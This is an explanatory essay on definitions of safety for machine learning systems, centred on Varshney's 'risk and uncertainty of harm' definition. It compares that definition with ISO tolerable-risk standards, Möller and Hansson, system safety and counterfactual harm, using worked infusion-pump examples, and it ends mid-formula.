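# Safety as minimising the risk and uncertainty of harm: statistical definitions for machine learning agents

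## What the definition says and the concepts it uses

Under one statistical definition, a machine learning system is safe to the extent that it minimises both the risk of harmful outcomes, meaning the harm expected from them, and the uncertainty about them, meaning the lack of knowledge about which of them can occur or how likely they are. Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research, proposed this definition for machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He and Homa Alemzadeh of the University of Virginia developed it further in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016, revised 2017), which applies it to surgical robots, self-driving cars, loan decisions and web products.

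Older branches of engineering mostly don't need a general definition of safety, because each has its own rules. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Varshney gave the examples of limits on how sharply a road may curve and the ban on lead paint on toys. Machine learning, which can be used to approve loans or diagnose patients, had few such rules in 2016, so Varshney looked for a definition that did not depend on the field.

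### The definition and its origin

Varshney defines safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". In his account, a system in some state receives an input and yields an outcome, which people may or may not want. Society can assign a cost to each outcome, though this is sometimes difficult. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a poor film recommendation is unwanted but not harmful. Risk is the expected value of the cost of harm. The uncertainty in the definition is epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remove.

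On this account, a designer has to reduce both "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". "Expected" has its everyday meaning here. An expected harm is one that designers have foreseen and can give a probability. An unexpected harm is one whose probability they underestimate, or which they leave out altogether.

Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the definition, but a designer has to minimise both risk and uncertainty only when outcomes can be severe enough to count as harms. Otherwise, minimising risk is enough.

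The idea came from philosophers of engineering. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objected to the traditional definition of safety as the inverse of risk because it leaves out gaps in knowledge. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), holds that an adequate concept of safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk, which is very close to Varshney's later wording. Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, reached a similar view from engineering practice, where designers also guard against dangers to which they cannot assign a meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, then sorted 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four categories and used the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain them. Varshney cites this work as a source of his definition and borrows the four categories. His contribution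 was to ask what the definition means for systems that learn from data.

### An agent that sets doses

Suppose a hospital lets a learned agent set the rate at which an infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream. A learned agent is a system that chooses actions using a rule fitted to data or experience, and this rule is called its policy. Here, the policy takes what the agent can observe, such as the patient's weight, age and blood pressure, and returns a dose rate.

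Suppose also that the hospital has agreed to assign a cost of 1,000 to a serious injury and 1 to minor discomfort. The threshold for harm is 100, so a serious injury is a harm and minor discomfort is not. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio reflects the hospital's judgement that one serious injury is as bad as a thousand cases of discomfort.

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. Take an invented policy under which a treatment ends in serious injury with probability 0.001, in minor discomfort with probability 0.05 and in neither with probability 0.949. The expected value of the cost is the sum of the costs, each multiplied by its probability:

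$$0.001 \times 1{,}000 + 0.05 \times 1 + 0.949 \times 0 = 1.05$$

The average cost per treatment approaches 1.05 units as the number of treatments grows, although no single treatment has that cost. Under Varshney's definition of risk, only harms count, so we leave out the discomfort and the risk is 1 unit per treatment.

### Learning from past cases

In practice the pump's designer has records of past patients, not the true distribution. Each record holds a patient's readings, which statisticians call features and write as *x*, and the dose that an experienced doctor chose, written as *y*. She also has a set of candidate rules *h*, each of which turns readings into a dose *h(x)*.

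To compare the candidates she needs a loss function, which gives a number to the error in a single case. A common choice is the squared difference between the rule's dose and the doctor's. Ideally she would pick the rule with the lowest expected loss over all the patients the pump could ever meet:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

In this formula *L* is the loss and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value. She cannot compute it without the true distribution, so she averages the loss over her *m* records instead:

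$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The hat over the *R* marks an estimate. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the candidate with the lowest such average. Suppose three records have doses of 4, 5 and 6 milligrams per hour. A rule that returns 4, 6 and 6 has losses of 0, 1 and 0, an average of one third. A rule that returns 4, 5 and 9 has losses of 0, 0 and 9, an average of 3. Both rules match the doctor on two of the three records, but empirical risk minimisation chooses the first because the squared loss penalises the second rule's large error heavily.

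Varshney explains that the method is justified mathematically because the average loss over the records converges to the true expected loss as the number of records grows. The guarantee is weaker when there are few records and the set of candidate rules is very flexible, since a flexible enough rule can fit chance patterns in the sample. Designers respond by restricting the candidates or penalising complicated ones, which is called structural risk minimisation.

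Varshney objects that the usual loss functions measure an abstract distance between predicted and true values, whereas safety concerns harms such as loss of life. The squared difference, for example, is the same for a dose 2 milligrams too high as for one 2 milligrams too low, and the same for a large adult as for a frail child. The harm an error does often depends on the features of the case as well as on the size of the error. A dosing agent could therefore have a very low average loss and still injure people, if its few bad errors affected the patients least able to tolerate them.

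Unlike a prediction alone, a policy also affects its own later inputs, because a dose given now changes the readings an hour later. Treating each whole treatment as one case with one outcome and one cost keeps the arithmetic simple.

### What the records leave out

Empirical risk minimisation works to the extent that past cases resemble future ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which the system operates. A pump agent that learned from adult patients faces a large shift when it is used on a children's ward. Statistical techniques can correct for some shifts, but only with information about how the conditions differ. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that designers may have no way of knowing what distribution their data came from.

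They encountered the problem at IBM while building a model to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some of the most useful features reflected contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern was real in the historical data but would not hold in future. The team couldn't have detected this from the low average loss. They found it because they had insisted on a model whose rules people could read.

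The same project showed a different kind of gap, which can arise even when conditions have not changed. One employee, in Australia, had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data contained nobody similar, so any prediction depended entirely on assumptions built into the type of model. The team sent such cases to a person for inspection.

Both gaps are examples of epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the probabilities or the possible outcomes. More information could in principle reduce it. Statisticians contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that remains even when the probabilities are known. Someone who throws a fair die knows the probabilities but still cannot predict the next number, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the die is bent, they also do not know how likely each number is. This extra uncertainty is epistemic, and a few thousand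 throws would remove most of it.

Two patients on the ward with identical readings may respond differently to the same dose. For an agent that sees only those readings, the difference is aleatoric. If the records include no patients with kidney failure, uncertainty about how often the policy overdoses them is epistemic. The possibility of a drug interaction that nobody has thought to list is also epistemic, since Hansson's sense of uncertainty includes cases in which the outcomes themselves are unknown. The qualification "in principle" matters because the missing knowledge may be practically impossible to gather. For example, no hospital would test doses on thousands of newborns to fill a gap in its data.

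Varshney and Alemzadeh also note that any system handles a finite number of cases, and over a small number the actual losses can be much worse than the expected loss, even under the best possible rule. They do not separate this clearly from the other gaps, but it seems closer to aleatoric uncertainty, because a hospital that knew every probability exactly could still have a run of bad outcomes by chance.

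Some decision theorists would reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty because they think probabilities can express every kind of ignorance. Varshney conceded in his talk that "a Bayesian sort of person" might see no distinction, but he follows Möller in keeping it.

### Three meanings of "risk"

Much confusion in discussions of safety comes from the word "risk", which has different technical meanings in decision theory, machine learning and safety standards.

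Decision theorists use "risk" and "uncertainty" for types of situation. A person decides "under risk" if she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "under uncertainty" if she does not know them or knows them too imprecisely. Hansson's example of a decision under risk is a bet at the roulette table, and his example of a decision under uncertainty is a choice between two dinner parties. By this standard, people hardly ever decide under risk outside a casino. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) notes that people who treat a real problem as a decision under risk have chosen to simplify it. That can be reasonable for a component with a long and well-documented record of failures, but it is much less reasonable for a new one.

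In machine learning, risk is the expected loss *R(h)*, and empirical risk is the average loss over the training data. Both are measured in the unit of the loss, which for the dosing rule above would be squared milligrams per hour. Even trivial errors contribute to the total, and the formula has no threshold above which an error counts as an injury.

Safety standards define risk in terms of harm. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it in its *risk* (2013) entry as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", a wording that goes back to a 1999 guide for writers of standards. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. This definition leaves open how to combine probability and severity. Many risk analysts multiply them, which gives an expected value.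 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this practice entered risk analysis with an influential American study of reactor safety in 1975, and severity is commonly measured by the number of deaths.

Multiplying probability by severity can give a rare, severe injury the same risk as a more likely, milder one. An injury with a severity of 1,000 units and a probability of 0.001 contributes 1 unit to the risk, and so does an injury with a severity of 200 units and a probability of 0.005. An analyst needs the separate probabilities and severities to treat the two injuries differently.

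Varshney defines risk as an expected value, as in machine learning, but counts only harms, as in the standards. The definition also assumes a probability distribution, as decision theorists require, so any figure for risk depends on the stated distribution. If the hospital revises its estimate of how often an overdose occurs, the calculated risk changes even though the pump has not. Because the estimate may be wrong, the definition of safety also includes epistemic uncertainty.

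### Two policies

Suppose now that the hospital can choose between two policies for its pump. In tests, policy A caused 10 serious injuries in 10,000 treatments. Policy B caused none in 200. Minor discomfort is below the threshold for harm, so only the injuries count towards the estimated risk:

| | Test treatments | Serious injuries | Estimated probability of serious injury | Estimated risk per treatment |
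|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 unit |
| Policy B | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 units |

A designer who chose the policy with the lowest average harm in the tests would install B, but the hospital knows far less about B than about A. A policy as dangerous as A would cause an average of only 0.2 serious injuries in 200 treatments, so B's clean record is weak evidence that it is safer. B may be much safer than A or considerably more dangerous.

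Under the definition, the hospital should minimise both risk and uncertainty, but policy B has the lower estimated risk and policy A has the lower uncertainty. Varshney gives no rate for trading one against the other, so the definition leaves open which policy is safer and which the hospital should use on its next patient.

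## Competing definitions of safety

Varshney's definition has many rivals, and safety professionals do not agree on one. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) put that question to 518 people in North America, mostly in construction, utilities, and oil and gas, and found no common definition. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, since just over half were safety professionals and 45 per cent had more than 20 years' experience. However, the respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent their professions. The words they used most were "risk", "hazard", "protect", "harm" and "control". None of these refers to a lack of knowledge, which is half of Varshney's definition.

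Raheemy and colleagues point out that definitions rest on agreement rather than scientific evidence, so nobody can prove one correct. One can still ask what a definition leaves out and whether relying on it would lead to bad decisions.

### Safety as tolerable risk

Most safety standards treat safety as a threshold. The usual wording comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), ISO/IEC's guide for the committees that draft standards, also known as Guide 51. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context under "the current values of society".

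Guide 51 also sets out a procedure for assessing risk. A manufacturer first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Next it lists the hazards (potential sources of harm) at every stage from installation to disposal. It estimates the risk from each hazard and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the product and repeats the assessment.

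ISO/IEC advise drafters to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. An infusion pump that counts as safe today might therefore stop counting as safe once a cheap sensor can detect overdoses early, even though the pump hasn't changed. The drafters deliberately let the level change, because every product carries some risk and they wanted a standard that manufacturers could meet.

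In clause 4.1, ISO/IEC describe "safe" as "the state of being protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". They say the public often misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards. They also advise against using the word as a label, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

This definition is more honest than a promise of no danger, but it allows a product to be called safe despite hazards that nobody has recognised. If two manufacturers make identical pumps, and one spends a year looking for hazards while the other spends a week, the second will probably have a shorter list and less work to do before it can call its pump safe. The procedure limits this problem by requiring manufacturers to look for reasonably foreseeable hazards, but the definition includes no measure of how thoroughly they looked or how reliable their estimates are.

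Aviation has a similar definition. A slide from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of safety as a state in which aviation risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". The slide also has a grid that multiplies a probability score by a severity score, each from 1 to 3, so an analyst has to choose a probability score even with no idea of the probability.

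ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification that covers AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in the AI. The last category matters most for learned systems, because a model can miss a pedestrian in fog even when no part is broken and the code has no mistakes. The specification describes properties that a manufacturer can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk".

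"Unreasonable" serves the same purpose here as "not tolerable" in Guide 51. A claim that rests on very little evidence should not convince anyone, so the quality of the manufacturer's knowledge also matters, although "unreasonable risk" does not refer to it. How much it matters depends on who has to be convinced. ISO already lists the specification for revision.

### Lifeboats on an unsinkable ship

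A product can meet a threshold for estimated risk because the estimate is wrong. This worried Möller, Hansson and the philosopher Martin Peterson, who published *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* in 2006. Hansson illustrated the problem the same year with the Titanic. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and people believed that the ship could not sink. It carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and about 1,500 people died when it sank.

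Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing new plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that the probability of sinking is extremely low, that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and that the money would save more lives elsewhere. By their analysis, the ship should therefore have no lifeboats. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result could be disastrous.

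Some invented numbers show how much depends on that possibility. Suppose the lifeboats cost 10 million dollars and would save 2,000 people if the ship sank, and the calculated probability of sinking is 1 in 200,000 over the ship's life. The lifeboats then save 0.01 lives on average, at a cost of 1,000 million dollars per life. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true probability of sinking is 1 in 100. The overall probability becomes

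$$0.99 \times 0.000005 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000105$$

The lifeboats now save about 0.21 lives on average, and the cost per life falls to about 48 million dollars. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such an error, and a 10 per cent chance of sinking if it occurs, the cost per life falls to about half a million dollars.

A Bayesian could reply that this is just a better calculation of risk. Once the analysts include their doubts about the model, lifeboats may be worth the money, and safety can be defined by risk alone. Hansson answers that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. In the example, the cost per life varies by a factor of 2,000 depending on two numbers for which the shipbuilder has no evidence. The analysts can include their doubts in the formula, but they cannot use it to work out how large those doubts should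 be.

Hansson gives no rule for deciding when there is enough protection. The plans for the lifeboats might also contain a mistake, which by his argument would justify a second set, and then a third.

The example is also about what an engineer should do, which is a slightly different question from what "safety" means. Someone who defines safety as low risk could still install the lifeboats if they thought the analysts' estimate was a poor guide to the true risk.

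### Möller's case that safety is intersubjective

Möller responds that nobody has access to the true risk. He argues that wherever people and technology interact, every evaluation of risk is an estimate and so involves some epistemic uncertainty. For example, a hospital can't look up the probability that its pump will injure a patient. He concludes that, strictly speaking, an objective concept of safety is unattainable.

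He proposes an "intersubjective" concept of safety, which roughly means a judgement that informed people can share and check against the same evidence, rather than whatever each person feels safety to be. He believes this comes as close as possible to an objective concept.

Möller's view does not fit ordinary speech very well. If inspectors find an old crack in a bridge, people will say the bridge was never safe, even if every expert had approved it the year before. Möller's view seems to imply that the bridge was safe relative to the evidence at the time. The view is more convincing as an account of decisions. A hospital must decide whether to use a pump before it knows how many patients the pump will injure, so it can only act on the evidence available.

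*Safety and decision-making* applies the idea to disputes between experts and the public. Möller argues that experts can know more than anyone else and still know too little, and that someone who cares about safety can reasonably take this into account. People often call the public irrational for rejecting activities that experts consider low-risk, but this criticism assumes, wrongly in Möller's view, that the public should follow the experts whenever the experts know more.

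Möller's *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009) argues that risk cannot be reduced to probability and harm. One reason is epistemic uncertainty, and another is the distribution of harm. Suppose two dosing policies each injure one patient in a thousand, but one spreads the injuries evenly while the other injures only very light patients. An analyst who calls them equally safe has made a value judgement about fairness. A third reason is that someone must decide which events to count. If a patient tampers with the pump to hurt himself, statistics about the injury won't settle whether it belongs in the pump's safety record.

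### How much of the dispute is verbal

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied to Möller, Hansson and Peterson in the journal *Safety Science* in 2009. He argued that safety is the antonym of risk after all, as long as risk includes uncertainty. On his view, a ship with a tiny calculated probability of sinking can still be high-risk, and therefore unsafe, if the calculations are doubtful.

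Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "risk". Both sides think that uncertainty matters and that low expected harm is not enough for safety. Möller, Hansson and Peterson define "risk" narrowly and treat uncertainty as a separate part of safety, while Aven includes uncertainty in risk. If Varshney used "risk" in Aven's sense, he could tell designers to minimise risk and mean much the same thing.

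The choice of words still has practical effects. The Society for Risk Analysis defines safety in its 2018 glossary as the antonym of risk, so that "a high safety means a low risk and vice versa". Transportstyrelsen quotes this on the same slide as its grid of probability and severity scores. A reader who combines the two will take a low score to mean high safety and leave uncertainty out of the assessment. Specialists can get confused too. In a table of existing definitions, Raheemy and colleagues credit Möller, Hansson and Peterson with the view that safety is a state of low risk, which those three reject. Standards define risk by probability and severity alone, so engineers are less likely to forget uncertainty if it has its own name.

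Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same words. Möller's points about distribution and about which events count would still need an answer, because neither concerns uncertainty.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered system safety, treats safety as an emergent property in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. It arises from how the parts of a system interact, and inspecting a single part won't reveal it, so she thinks analysts often examine the wrong thing. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to AI, and treats an AI system as including the software, the people who use it and the institutions around it.

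The first lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Suppose a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds into a drug pump whose software uses kilograms. The pump reliably delivers the dose its designers specified for that number, but the patient receives more than twice the right amount. Conversely, a pump that often breaks down may still be safe if it always stops and sounds an alarm, and the patient can manage without the drug for a few minutes.

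Dobbe's best evidence comes from accident investigations. In 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car, running on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. American investigators agreed that he and the truck driver had both made errors, but also found that the car's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. Two years later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and failing to supervise its drivers. Testing the cars' software alone would not have revealed these problems.

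These cases show that the wider system can contribute to an accident. They are weaker evidence that a system-wide analysis would have prevented it, because the investigators already knew what had gone wrong.

System safety also defines "hazard" differently from Guide 51, where a hazard is any potential source of harm. Leveson defines it as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions in the environment. Designers identify such states and write constraints to keep the system out of them. A constraint might be a physical limit on the pump, a rule that a nurse must check the readings, or a regulation.

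Dobbe describes four conditions for controlling any process safely, to help designers find the constraints they need. The controller, which may be a person, a program or both, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. Leveson says that accidents often happen when this model does not match the real process.

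Dobbe is sceptical about probabilities. He argues that training can make a dangerous output less likely but can't guarantee that it will never occur. Training also combines many dangerous scenarios into one objective without listing them or specifying how to guard against each.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a single average. But constraints do not give guarantees either. The nurse may forget to check the readings, and the alarm may fail. A hospital choosing between two imperfect constraints will want to know how often each fails, and system safety has no single measure for such comparisons. It can also miss hazards, because somebody has to think of the dangerous states. Dobbe accepts that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write good models and constraints for them.

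On this view, a safety assessment can also become outdated. Leveson warns that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, for example when managers are under pressure to cut costs. She wants operators to keep checking whether the system itself has changed, whereas Guide 51 calls for reviewing the tolerable level of risk when knowledge or technology changes.

### AI safety as a field of research

"AI safety" is also the name of a research field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They call this the Safety Conception. This definition covers biased decisions and leaks of private data as well as terrorism and the loss of human control over advanced AI.

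Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that many researchers accept this broad definition in theory but use a narrower one in practice. Some focus on catastrophes that future systems might cause. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machine learning safety should emphasise "long-term and long-tail risks". Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, a view that Harding and Kirk-Giannini find in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely on selected quotations from papers and websites, which show that the narrower definitions exist but not how common they are.

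They then look for the most useful definition, which should both explain what existing research has in common and help to reduce harm. They argue that a focus on future catastrophes does not meet the first criterion, since most technical research uses present models and applies to ordinary harms too. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training data contained such material. A focus on engineering would exclude theoretical work, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

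For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm because it never rules out a useful project in advance.

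This argument is weaker than it looks. A community that funds the most effective projects will do best almost by definition, as long as it can identify them, but real funders often can't. The comparison also omits the possibility that a narrower community might do better in practice if it developed expertise that a broader one lacked.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer two objections. The first is that their definition includes everything. They reply that it excludes, for example, research on whether the power of AI systems is legitimate, or on transparency as a value in itself. The second is that their definition would harm research on catastrophes. They reply that this research would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. They suspect it would not come first, but offer no estimate.

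Varshney defines the safety of a system, while they define a field that studies systems, so their rejection of the engineering view does not count against his definition, even though it comes from engineering. Their field would include both research on how to reduce risk and uncertainty and research that has nothing to do with statistics.

### Accidents and attacks

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition includes harms that people cause deliberately. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate these from accidents. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes "despite uncertainties in inputs, goals, training data, or deployment conditions", and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 uses "safety" more broadly, to include malicious use.

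Lin and colleagues explain the difference with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes a letter, the checksum no longer matches and Bob knows something is wrong. The checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new one. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to defend against attacks, even though accidents can do the same damage.

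A nurse using a drug pump may enter a patient's weight as 600 kilograms instead of 60 by mistake, or someone may do it to hurt the patient. A maximum dose would help in both cases. However, an attacker who discovers the maximum can look for a harmful dose just below it, so the frequency of past mistakes is a poor guide to the danger from attacks.

Lin and colleagues accept that safety and security depend on each other. An attacker who takes control of a car can make it crash, and a system that does not check its inputs properly is easier to manipulate. Some cases are hard to classify. If a chatbot helps someone who openly asks for help with a crime, the harm is intended, so it does not fit their definition of safety, but nobody has attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. They list deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, which stretches their definition of security.

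Varshney asks designers to reduce uncertainty, for instance by collecting more data. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety instead requires the system to avoid harm despite uncertainty, which a designer might achieve by making it cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Their definition also sets no acceptable level of risk, so read literally, it would class almost every useful machine as unsafe.

### One pump under five definitions

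Suppose a hospital tests a new dosing policy, C, in 20,000 treatments and two patients suffer serious injuries, so the estimated probability of serious injury is 0.0001. If the hospital assigns a loss of 1,000 units to each injury, the estimated risk is 0.1 units per treatment. The hospital tolerates a risk of up to 0.5 units, so the policy seems well within the limit.

None of the test patients had kidney failure. On the ward where the hospital plans to use the pump, 2 per cent of patients do, and their bodies clear the drug more slowly. If *q* is the unknown probability that policy C seriously injures one of these patients, the average risk on the ward is

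$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 1{,}000 \times q = 0.098 + 20q$$

If *q* is 0.0001, as for other patients, the risk is still 0.1 units. If *q* is 0.2, the risk is about 4.1 units, more than eight times the tolerable level. The risk reaches the tolerable level when *q* is about 0.02, and the tests provide no evidence about whether the true value is above or below that.

| Definition | Is the pump safe on this ward? |
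|---|---|
| Tolerable risk (ISO/IEC) | Yes, if nobody has recognised kidney failure as a hazard. Otherwise the hospital must estimate the risk first |
| More than low risk (Möller, Hansson) | Less safe than its estimated risk suggests |
| Property of the whole system (Leveson, Dobbe) | No, unless the ward keeps patients with kidney failure off the agent |
| Preventing harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | No answer, because the definition applies to research |
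| Avoiding unintended harm (Lin and colleagues) | Nobody knows yet |

The pump could count as safe only under Guide 51, and in this case it probably would not. Doctors know that kidney failure affects dosing, so a competent manufacturer would list it as a hazard. The gap in the definition matters more for dangers that nobody could reasonably foresee. If the untested condition were an interaction with a drug that does not exist yet, for example, the pump would count as safe under clause 4.1 until someone recognised the hazard.

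Möller and Hansson's view works best for comparing policies. By their standard, Policy C is less safe than a policy with the same estimated risk that the hospital has also tested on patients with kidney failure. But they set no limit on how much ignorance is acceptable, so their view does not clearly settle whether Policy C is safe. Aven would reach a similar conclusion and call the pump's risk high. For Lin and colleagues, whether the policy is safe depends on how the pump would actually treat these patients, which the tests cannot show.

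Under system safety, the hospital can immediately require a blood test before treatment and have a doctor set the dose for anyone with kidney failure. If staff follow the rule, and the remaining patients resemble those the pump was tested on, the estimate of 0.1 units applies again and the pump is well within the tolerable level. That estimate does not include the risk to patients with kidney failure from a doctor's dosing.

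## Deciding which outcomes count as harm

In the examples so far, the hospital simply agreed that a serious injury has a cost of 1,000 units and that an outcome with a cost below 100 is not a harm. Every figure for risk depends on choices like these. A designer has to decide where to get the costs, how severe an outcome must be to count as harm, and whether a bad outcome counts against an agent if it would have happened anyway.

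### Where the costs come from

An ordinary loss function measures the size of an error, not the harm it does, and the same error can harm a large adult and a frail child differently. What counts as harm also depends on whose interests are considered. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of a model for approving loans for solar panels to poor people in rural India. Applicants want approval even if they are unlikely to repay. The lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society also wants the system to be fair to different religions and castes. The usual loss function matches the lender's view. Using applicants' surnames, which in that area indicate religion and caste, raised the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair, and so made the model worse from society's point of view.

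One way to set the severity of each outcome is to ask people. The hospital could ask patients and doctors how many cases of minor discomfort would be as bad as one serious injury. This is manageable for a loan decision, where the system can only approve or refuse. It is much harder for a surgical robot, because nobody can list all the ways an operation might go, let alone rate how bad each would be.

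For robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using records of past incidents. Alemzadeh, Leveson and others had studied 14 years of reports on robotic surgery in a US Food and Drug Administration database of adverse events involving medical devices. The reports gave information on the causes and severity of incidents and how surgical teams recovered. Designers can use this information to focus safety measures on the situations that lead to serious injuries.

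Incident records are a limited source for judging how severe each harm is. They contain only what somebody reported, and they can't include a kind of accident that has not happened yet. They can show that one incident interrupted an operation and another killed a patient, but someone still has to decide how many interruptions are as bad as a death.

### The severity threshold

A threshold can produce strange results. Suppose policy D makes every patient severely nauseous for a day, and the hospital gives this a cost of 90 units. Since 90 is below the threshold of 100, policy D counts as causing no harm and its risk is 0. Policy A, which seriously injures one patient in a thousand, has a risk of 1 unit. If the hospital then raises the cost of nausea from 90 to 101, the risk of policy D jumps from 0 to 101.

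The hospital would not have to install policy D, however, because Varshney and Alemzadeh still want designers to minimise the expected cost of outcomes below the threshold. On this reading, the threshold only determines where extra precautions against uncertainty are worthwhile. This is reasonable because precautions have drawbacks. For instance, a model that people can read may be less accurate, and sending unusual cases to a doctor takes time.

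Designers need to know how bad an outcome could be before they can decide whether to reduce their uncertainty about it. If they have never thought of a particular drug interaction, they can't judge whether it falls above or below the threshold. The safest approach is to treat unfamiliar conditions as potentially harmful until there is evidence that they are not.

### Delayed and hypothetical consequences

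Varshney and Alemzadeh look for "immediate human costs" to decide whether an application raises safety issues, so they exclude most of what they call data products, such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filters. They accept that someone who sees an advertisement for a badly paid job instead of a well-paid one might end up with a lower quality of life, but they do not regard "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue.

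Delay is a poor reason for excluding a consequence. A drug that causes cancer after 20 years harms people, just as one that causes a heart attack the same afternoon does. Being hypothetical is not a much better reason. If "hypothetical" means unlikely, the calculation of risk already allows for that by multiplying the severity of the harm by a small probability. If it means that nobody knows whether the consequence will occur, that is epistemic uncertainty, which designers should reduce under the paper's own definition of safety.

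They also argue that uncertainty matters less for these products because companies can train and test them on billions of examples. This is true of what the companies measure, usually clicks, but a company can know precisely how often people click on a video and still know very little about how watching it affects them.

The exclusion also applies however many people are affected. Suppose a recommendation system makes each of its billion users slightly worse off, by 0.01 units. Each loss is far below the threshold, so the risk is 0. Yet together the losses come to 10 million units, as much as 10,000 serious injuries on the hospital's scale. A second system might seriously injure one user in 100,000 and leave the rest unaffected. The average loss would be the same, but all of it would count as harm.

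The best reply is that the threshold can apply to many people at once. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow society to assign a cost to a set of events as well as to a single event, so it could judge the billion small losses together. The cost of the set would not have to equal the sum of the losses. Many people would refuse to let someone die to spare a billion others a moment's irritation, and they could give the set a cost well below 10 million units. This reply keeps the threshold, but recommendation and advertising could no longer be excluded outright, since somebody would have to estimate the combined effect first. The result would also depend on how people group the events, so a company that assesses each small change to its system separately may never reach the threshold.

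### Harm compared with what would have happened

So far, the cost of an outcome has not depended on what caused it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that this leaves out something people care about, and they illustrate it with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Drug 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are the same:

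$$\text{Drug 1: } 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8 \qquad \text{Drug 2: } 0.8$$

An agent that considers only the outcomes has no reason to prefer either drug. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour drug 1 because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it. Drug 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own.

Their definition starts from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. To calculate this, they use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that work out each variable from its causes and from chance factors that nobody observes. One can use a patient's actual outcome to infer what those chance factors probably were, then change the treatment in the equations and work out what would have happened instead. If the possible outcomes form a list, the harm done by an action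 is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

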